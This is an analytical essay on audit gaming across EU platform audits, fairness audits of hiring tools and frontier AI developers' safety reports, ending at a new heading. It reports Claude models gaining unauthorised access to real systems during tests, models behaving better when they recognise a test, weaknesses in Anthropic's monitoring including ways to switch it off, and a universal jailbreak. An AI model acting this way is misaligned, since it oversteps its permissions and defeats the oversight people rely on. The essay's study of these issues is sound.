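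The company that hires and pays the yearly auditor must also check the auditor's skills and independence, following steps set out in EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the auditor normally gives an overall opinion too. If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific fixes, and the company must respond in a separate report.

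The company must publish the audit report but may remove sensitive information. *Beyond the Checkbox* was written without access to the confidential annexes, which contain the detailed test procedures. The Commission also refused a request for one large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment, and the European Ombudsman (2026) found that the refusal was maladministration.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions from the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it is partly describing its own work.

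| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In another article, KPMG counts 18 negative reports in the first round. This number may differ because of how KPMG treated the two reports without an overall opinion.

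A platform can receive a negative overall opinion even if it meets most of its duties. This is why 19 of the 23 reports in 2025 were negative although 79% of the individual conclusions were positive. The number of negative reports therefore doesn't show that the auditors were strict. The number of negative conclusions also depends on how auditors divide up the law. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion again for every duty within the article.

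The improvement between the two rounds is also uncertain. The shares for single duties add up to 100%, so they leave out cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor checks 100 duties and gives 70 positive conclusions, 15 positive with comments and 15 negative. A year later the platform is no better, but the Commission is investigating ten of the failures and the auditor declines to judge them. Of the remaining 90 conclusions, 78% are positive and only 6% are negative, so the platform appears to have improved.

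Auditors were hardest on duties they could easily check. In 2025, 43% of conclusions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. On the duty to properly identify and assess systemic risks, only 5% were negative, 45% were positive with comments, and in 18% the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor can look for missing notices in a log, but the law has no comparable test for a poor assessment of the risk to an election. Platforms may also be worse at sending notices than at assessing risks. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

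### Whose definitions the auditors used

The Act uses terms such as "timely" and "reasonable certainty" without giving numbers, so someone has to decide what they mean. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that the accounting firm EY had largely left this to Facebook. EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and, where available, added "management's definition". Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

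Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, though he values the audits for revealing such figures.

The problem comes partly from the Commission's audit rules, under which auditors should define their criteria on the basis of information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible measurements, because the Act requires an auditor to check compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. The rules can support either Holznagel's view or EY's, and EY's was easier to audit.

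This choice can decide the result. Platforms may not show targeted advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult in the audit. Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, which protects children who give their real age but not those who lie.

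YouTube's auditors, also from EY, wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguished minors from adults, but published no error rate. KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it lacked the evidence to determine whether the feed had responded properly to users' settings throughout the audit period, and it gave a negative conclusion. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram received positive conclusions on the same duty, although their auditors faced similar difficulties. *Beyond the Checkbox* notes that auditors gave negative conclusions when they admitted limits and positive ones when they made unsupported claims. The study covers only four reports by two firms, so this may be a difference between EY and KPMG. If the pattern is more general, platforms would benefit from hiring auditors who express fewer doubts.

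The auditors also limited their conclusions about the platforms' algorithms. EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code to check that the main factors in its recommendations matched its public description. But EY's report gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers. One reason EY gave was that algorithms may not work as intended, which Holznagel considers a good reason to test them. The Commission's rules require such tests only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", so an auditor can avoid testing by concluding that it has no such doubts.

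### Auditors who gave no opinion

In its first Facebook audit, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, and KPMG skipped six in its TikTok audit. The Commission was investigating the platforms over these provisions, and the auditors said the Commission might hold important evidence that they had not seen. EY added that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows an auditor to skip auditing a duty for this reason.

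Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong. Those three firms did 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Auditors are right to be careful about evidence they haven't seen, but this practice makes them least likely to judge the duties that worry the regulator most. They could instead say what evidence they haven't seen and still report what they found.

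In its audit of X, by contrast, FTI Consulting judged X's duties to manage systemic risks even though the Commission was already investigating how X managed them, and it gave negative conclusions on some of these duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not give it to FTI. X also refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might eventually disagree with them.

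X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X's second report contained no negative conclusion on any individual duty, though BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

X's change of auditor comes closer to a documented case of opinion shopping than anything the auditors described in interviews. X received a critical report, rejected its advice and hired a firm whose industry guidance made a similar report unlikely. This sequence doesn't prove X's motive, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require companies to change auditors periodically. AliExpress was the only other service among the original 19 to switch. Pornhub has kept FTI, even though FTI has now found it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026,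 *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### What the Commission found later

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still reply. EY's first audits gave users no warning, but the finding does not contradict them, because they gave no opinion on whether Meta had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks.

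AliExpress is a similar case. Its first auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on its systemic risk duties, and the Commission has since fined the company €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is trying to overturn that fine with the US government's support.

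A company can also influence a regulator's own checks. In late 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tried to make scam advertisements harder for regulators to find in its public ad library (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library was not meant to mislead anyone and that "to suggest otherwise is disingenuous" (Identity Week). Meta also said that the removals were part of genuine enforcement against fraud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The two accounts are partly compatible, because deleting a scam advertisement protects users whatever the reason. But if a company concentrates on the advertisements a regulator is likely to see, the regulator's searches will no longer show how common scams are on the whole platform.

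### Vague wording and the company's choices

In both fields, people working under the same wording produced very different audits. FTI used readability tests to check whether X's terms were in plain language and stated its benchmark, while EY usually repeated the law's wording. New York's DNA laboratory tested its software with analysts' own estimates of the number of contributors, while Maryland's used the true number. A thin audit can therefore pass under vague wording, though the wording doesn't stop anyone from doing a more thorough one.

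| | DNA software | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rules fixed** | Topics to cover, such as accuracy and precision | A yearly audit, a conclusion on each duty and publication |
| **What they left open** | Pass marks, sample sizes and limits on use | The meaning of many terms and how to test algorithms |
| **Who filled the gaps** | The laboratory, sometimes with the developer's help | The platform's managers and the audit firms |
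| **Who chose the auditor** | The laboratory usually did the work itself | The platform |

For DNA software, the wording of the standard seems to have done more harm than any company's choices. The laboratories did not need to look for a lenient auditor, because their existing practices met the standard. A requirement to name the samples for which the software is unreliable would have changed all five reports.

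Better wording would help less with the platforms. Precise definitions would have stopped Facebook from setting some of its own benchmarks, but X could still have replaced its auditor. Much of the silence about systemic risks came from guidance written by the audit industry, not from the Act or the platforms.

In July 2025 the Commission made one part of the law more specific by issuing guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms compared their own measures with them in their 2026 reports. Scott and Jahangir report that Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated", while Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rejected that argument. But FTI had also found Pornhub non-compliant the year before, so the guidelines may have mattered less than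 the auditor's willingness to disagree with its client.

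## How the choice of measure, sample and access changes the result

Precisely worded rules can stop a company from setting its own benchmarks, but an audit that follows them and reports only true numbers can still mislead readers about how a system treats people. The result depends heavily on which measure the auditor uses, which people are in the sample, and how much of the system the auditor can see.

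### Measuring at the median

For hiring tools that score applicants, New York's rule compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 50 in each group score above the median. Both groups have a rate of 0.5, so the impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0, the best possible result. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to group A, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no one from group B, and the impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.

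The ratio recovers slowly as the employer interviews more people. The next 80 places go to 30 people from group A and 50 from group B. If these people are evenly mixed, the top 60 will contain 35 from group A and 25 from group B, for a ratio of 0.71. The ratio doesn't reach 0.8 until the employer interviews about 70 people.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*. All four worked for Holistic AI, a firm that audits tools under the law. In one of their examples, both groups average 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 8% of the more spread-out group scores above 70 and almost nobody in the other group does. The median ratio is still 1.0, so it misses this difference. Comparing average scores, as the city's first draft did, would have missed it too.

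They also examined ten models that a recruitment company had trained, using scores for 77,460 candidates. The company passed candidates at a score of 50 out of 100, so the researchers could compare the ratio at the median with the ratio at the real cut-off. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three, a ratio fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. Under one of these models, the ratio for multiracial candidates was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In another of the three, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. In a fourth comparison, a ratio fell below 0.8 only at the median. In the other 16, the two methods agreed on whether any group's ratio was below 0.8.

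Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. The average also failed to show the gap for those multiracial candidates, but the share showed it. If the employer uses a fixed cut-off, the simplest remedy is to calculate the ratio at that cut-off, as Filippi and colleagues recommend. Gerchick and colleagues also criticised the published New York audits for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools. One advantage of using the median is that an auditor can't search for a more flattering cut-off.

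### Choosing between measures

Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 30 of 100 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 90 people. It makes no mistakes about either group, but its impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. A second lender approves 45 people from each group, for a ratio of 1.0, but it must turn down at least 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to at least 15 in group B who won't. Because the groups' repayment rates differ, no lender can both avoid all mistakes and have a ratio of 1.0.

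An honest auditor could defend either measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a company could instead calculate many measures and report only those on which its system does well. A company could also keep to one measure and change which characteristics, such as race, the analysis includes. The paper shows that both tricks work on real datasets, but not that companies use them.

To prevent this, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose a multiverse analysis, which calculates the result for many reasonable combinations of choices. Three choices with two options each would give eight results, and a reader could see whether the system looks fair in all of them or only in one.

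### Publishing the best of several audits

A company can also choose among results that differ by chance. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, although it may not treat new people fairly. The term is based on "p-hacking", in which researchers reanalyse their data until a result looks statistically significant. A company can do this deliberately or by accident. Repeating an audit and publishing only the best result has the same effect.

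Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 0.50 for group A and 0.35 for group B. The true impact ratio is 0.70, but an auditor who samples 200 people from each group will get a slightly different answer each time. The audit will show a ratio of at least 0.8 whenever this difference is zero or more:

difference = group B's rate in the sample − 0.8 × group A's rate in the sample

On average, the difference is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05. Its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies from sample to sample, is:

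√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200 + 0.8² × 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200) = 0.044

Zero is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.044 = 1.14 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, a result at least that high occurs about 13% of the time, so a single honest audit will pass this tool about one time in eight.

Suppose the company runs five audits, each on different applicants, and publishes only the best. The chance that all five show a ratio below 0.8 is 0.87⁵, about 0.50, so about half the time the company will have a passing result to publish, and every number in the report will be true. If the audits share some applicants, their results will tend to agree, and the chance of having a passing result will be between 13% and 50%.

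A company may have a good reason to repeat an audit. Even if the true rates are both 0.50, an audit of this size will show a ratio below 0.8 about 3% of the time, so the company may reasonably suspect a fluke. The problem is stopping at the first good result and not reporting the others.

The company loses this advantage if it must choose which applicants to audit in advance, such as everyone who applies in March, and publish that result whatever it is. The biased tool's chance of passing then stays at 13%, however many other audits the company runs.

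Reporting every run also works. About 87% of the time, at least four of the five results will be below 0.8, so a single pass won't mislead the reader. The reader can also combine the samples into one with 1,000 people in each group, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.020, and the biased tool then passes about 0.6% of the time.

### What happens with real data

Black and colleagues used mortgage data from Boston to show how the choice of sample can change the result. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The model built with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on one division its gap was under 7 points, the smallest of the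 four. A company could make this model look like the fairest by reporting only that test.

A single test run in good faith can also mislead if the people in it differ from those the model is later used on. When the researchers trained and tested models on data from Suffolk county, which includes Boston, the logistic regression model had a gap of 9 points, compared with 31 points in a more rural area nearby.

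Black and colleagues recommend that companies register their testing plans, record every analysis and publish confidence intervals, which show how far a result could be off by chance. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 100 of 200 people in one group and 82 of 200 in another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.82, which seems to pass, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.02, so the result would look inconclusive if the interval were published.

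A registered plan offers less protection if the company has already looked at the data. Black and colleagues acknowledge that pre-registration has important limits outside experiments. They also suggest that regulators test models on a set of people whose data the company has never seen, much as regulators test banks against crises the banks can't predict. The regulator would have to keep changing the set, because developers can gradually fit their models even to a hidden test if they see enough results from it.

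### Who has to prove what

US courts already guard against chance results, but mainly to protect defendants. People who sue over disparate impact often have to show that the gap between groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that companies should face similar scrutiny when they claim their models are fair.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the burden of proof affects what a company will share. An auditor can presume that a tool complies and look for strong evidence that it doesn't, or presume that it doesn't comply and ask the company for strong evidence that it does. New York's rules refer to "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies. This matters because a test can produce significant evidence against a presumption but never for it.

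The table applies both presumptions to the earlier example, with a standard of 0.8 and a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption. The biased tool has true selection rates of 0.50 and 0.35, and the fair tool selects half of each group.

| People in each group | Presuming compliance: chance of catching the biased tool | Presuming non-compliance: chance that the fair tool clears itself |
|---|---|---|
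| 50 | 14% | 29% |
| 200 | 31% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 81% | Over 99% |

If the auditor presumes compliance, a company with a biased tool gains by handing over as little data as possible. Presuming non-compliance instead gives a company with a fair tool a reason to hand over more, but it disadvantages small employers. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would fail the audit about 70% of the time even if its tool were perfectly fair.

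### What each kind of access reveals

These calculations assume that the auditor sees the tool's real results. Many auditors complain that they can't get the access they need, and Cen and Alur examine what auditors could learn from different kinds of access.

Training data can show that a group is barely represented, but it can't alone show how the finished model behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data. The training procedure can't show this either, though it may reveal a questionable goal. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting or drop it.

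An auditor might also see the model's structure without the numbers it learned in training. When X published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed, but they still couldn't tell exactly how the system would behave.

Cen and Alur compare testing a trained model's outputs to crash-testing a car, and seeing its internal numbers to inspecting every part. They argue that auditors should at least be able to choose inputs and see the outputs. This access reveals few trade secrets, and the same test works after the company redesigns its model. But outputs can't show what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice or how to fix a fault.

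How much an auditor can conclude from outputs also depends on whether the test finds a violation. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, give the example of a flight-search site that claims to list the cheapest flights first. One expensive flight listed above a cheaper one is enough to disprove the claim, but a thousand searches without a violation don't prove it. If 0.3% of searches broke the rule, an auditor would still have about a 5% chance of finding no violation in 1,000 random searches. On a site with ten million searches a day, that rate would mean 30,000 violations.

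Some standards are too vague to test this way. An auditor can easily check whether a site shows advertisements to users who give their age as under nine, but to check that it never recommends "shocking videos" to them, someone has to decide what is shocking.

### When the company may not be candid

Output tests also depend on the company giving the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. Cen and Alur wrote that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", although they listed manipulation as a topic for future work. Later research does not support this guarantee, because a company can make a model look fairer to an auditor than it is.

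This research consists of proofs and experiments on existing datasets, so it shows what is possible, and it relies on a few outside reports for evidence of what companies do. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the Reuters investigation of Meta's ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used, then repeatedly run the same searches to delete the scam advertisements the regulators would find. Meta denied any intent to mislead.

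Other cases are more ambiguous. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions inconsistent data that Meta gave to researchers, and a study of political polarisation that drew criticism because Facebook's algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Neither case shows that Meta meant to mislead the researchers. Companies make mistakes with data and change their algorithms for many reasons.

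Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors use test cases whose right answers they already know. Someone auditing a content filter could collect posts that any fair filter should allow. If the company's answers are wrong more often than a competent model's would be, the auditor has reason to doubt them. The researchers prove that the auditor must keep these cases private, because the check is ineffective if the company knows what the auditor expects.

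Tests on census records and photographs of celebrities measured how much unfairness a company could hide from an auditor who checked between 100 and 5,000 cases. When the model's task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, that amount shrank to nothing as the auditor added cases. In the other tests shown, a company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor checked many cases. The results differ because some tasks are harder than others. Good models rarely misjudge a smile, so false answers stand out. On harder tasks, models often make mistakes even when nobody has manipulated their answers, so a company's false answers look like ordinary errors.

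These experiments assume that the company recognises every question from the auditor, so an auditor who can pass for an ordinary user may do better. But the company can still change its model after the audit.

### Surprise samples

Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding the auditor's choice of cases from the company. The two agree on a large pool of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then looks up the answers for a smaller sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading database entries without revealing which ones. This prevents the company from tailoring its answers to the sample. The auditor sees only the answers in the sample, which helps protect the company's secrets.

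The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it has checked elsewhere, for example through the company's public service. If a tenth of the company's answers are false and the company can't recognise the checked cases, 20 checked cases give the auditor a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of catching at least one false answer. If only one answer in a hundred is false, the chance falls to 18%.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much a surprise sample would help. With 50 checked cases from a dataset on criminal defendants, the chance of catching a company that was hiding racial disparity rose from 68% to 90%. In a dataset on hate speech, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

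These figures probably overstate the benefit. They are based on the assumption that a company facing an ordinary audit would hide half of the gap between groups, while one facing a surprise sample would hide all of it to be safe. That assumption accounts for the higher detection rates. A company willing to risk failing the audit could give fewer false answers and would be harder to catch.

The method is fast, since a lookup in the largest database the researchers tested took less than four seconds. But a company can pass the audit and still treat its users unfairly if the pool doesn't resemble them.

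### Proving which model is in use

A surprise sample can't show whether a company keeps using the model it showed the auditor. Cryptography can help with this. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the process for an insurance company that uses a secret model to decide claims:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the model. Nobody can see inside, and the insurer can't swap the contents.
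2. It gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the agreed standard on the test data. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
3. When the model later decides a customer's claim, the insurer gives the customer a similar proof that the decision came from the committed model.

An insurer that switched models could not produce the last proof. Special hardware can also protect an audit's integrity, but then the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

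Proofs of fairness take a lot of computing. *FairZK* (2025) reports a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but large language models have billions. *FairZK* saves time by calculating fairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't measure how the model treated a particular set of applicants. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) tested a system for such proofs on an example of financial risk auditing, but left trials with companies for future work. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cryptographic methods were intrusive, technically restrictive and still awaiting adoption.

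A valid proof can also be misleading. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could be over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. This can happen if the company knows the test data before it commits to a model. The researchers found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. They propose that auditors use fresh test data, independent of both the model and its training data. An auditor who reuses a test after the company has seen much of it loses this protection.

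Even with fresh data, cryptography doesn't improve a poorly chosen measure. The company in the median example could prove cryptographically that its ratio was 1.0, and the employer would still interview no one from group B.

Most of these defences also depend on the auditor being honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that a proof can show that a fairness measure was calculated correctly without showing that the auditor fed in the model's real answers. It proposes a system, AUDITOPUS, to deal with companies that act through a colluding auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client may not need to falsify anything to give it a favourable result, because accepting the client's choice of measure or sample can be enough.

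## Frontier AI developers' safety reports and outside reviews of them

The choice of measure, sample and access matters just as much in audits of general-purpose AI models. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, usually control all three and also decide whether to release the model. State laws and a voluntary accord with the White House have begun to add some duties, but the companies still make most of the choices.

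### How a developer assesses its own models

A developer typically writes a safety framework, which lists the dangers it will look for and sets how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards are needed. Its staff then choose tests, run them on a new model and judge whether the results are good enough for release. Around the release date, the company publishes the results in a document often called a system card. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also periodically publishes a longer report on the overall danger its models pose.

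Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, in high-stakes settings; AI that automates research and development; and models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out harms such as misinformation and job losses. That choice is easy to defend in a report about catastrophes, but a reader who hears only that "risk is low" may not know which risks Anthropic meant.

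The company can also rewrite its criteria. The August report lists changes to Anthropic's framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for weapons. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the latest version of the framework had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. When a company changes a threshold between two reports, readers can't simply compare its verdicts, even though the new threshold may well be better.

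Developers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar results. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed almost as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then keeping from the public. OpenAI released a version to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that the public had no idea whether the safeguards were good enough.

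Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Auditors of hiring tools at least have the four-fifths rule to argue about. AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. A developer that picks a weak test may therefore be gaming its audit, or it may have no better test.

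### METR's review of the August 2026 report

METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety reports. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument without running new tests or interviewing its staff.

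Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, whereas in February it had called the risk very low. It argues that the models probably lack hidden abilities strong enough to do great damage. It also considers severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, partly because its tests would probably have found it. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic argues, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the harm.

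METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason a model is safe matters because developers keep making their models more capable. Training and safeguards that keep one model safe may also work for a more capable successor, but if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance applies only to that model. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July. By the time METR published its review 14 weeks later, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

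METR's doubt about the methods also limits what anyone can learn from the finding. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a company's method gives a finding of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. That finding multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.70 = 1.36, which raises the reader's confidence from 80% to only 84%. If the method gave a finding of "low" only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the reader's confidence would rise to 97%. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic's methods, since measuring them would require testing the methods on models already known to be dangerous. Any audit based on behaviour is also weaker if models recognise a test and behave better during it. METR (2026) had raised this problem in March about Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among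 its own report's limitations.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some of the withheld material concerned gaps in coverage and simple ways to switch the monitoring off, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). Anthropic said it withheld these details to keep them out of search engines and the data used to train future models.

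That is a sensible precaution, but it made the public version too favourable to Anthropic, even if nobody intended it, because the company could safely publish the strengths of its monitoring and had good reason to hide the weaknesses. According to the blog's account of the public version, about half of the text that Claude produces when working as an agent inside Anthropic passes through one of the monitors at some point, and software then picks out about 50 cases a week for people to read. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring earlier in the year found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

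Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic had acknowledged some of the same uncertainties in its own report, including the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The two organisations seem to disagree more about how much confidence the evidence allows than about what could be wrong.

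### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR (2026) had already reached a similarly mixed verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had to rely on that evidence alone.

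Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and said it had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. In a small survey, this can make a result look unanimous when it isn't, for example if nine of ten employees say a model can't replace a researcher and the tenth leaves the question blank. METR called the error a significant issue but didn't accuse Anthropic of making it on purpose.

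METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. So a self-audit can reach the right answer with a poor argument. The company can then truthfully say that an outside reviewer agreed with it, and readers who stop there will miss most of what the reviewer found.

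In November, METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's report said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a different impression, with a central estimate of just under two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

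Anthropic's public statement accurately summarized its best estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it left out the uncertainty. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is nearly as consistent with a true value above two as with one below it. An employer makes the same omission when it publishes an impact ratio of 0.82 without its confidence interval.

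### What Anthropic's own search missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. According to *Agents and AI Security* (2026), one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

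Anthropic had found the first three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the number of transcripts and the company's wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

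The mistake came to light before METR had examined anything, because having to hand over the files made Anthropic's staff look again. An outside review can therefore improve a self-audit before the reviewer starts work. Even so, the final search still relied on one of Anthropic's own models to assess the behaviour of other models.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, a reading that Tim Hua criticised on the forum LessWrong the same day. Anthropic sent Congress a letter in similar terms, which it later walked back. A month after the first disclosure, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems ("motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task). The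 basic facts of the first three incidents had barely changed. A company investigating an incident with its own model has an obvious interest in blaming the configuration, but Anthropic did correct itself publicly within weeks.

### Time, access and the right to publish

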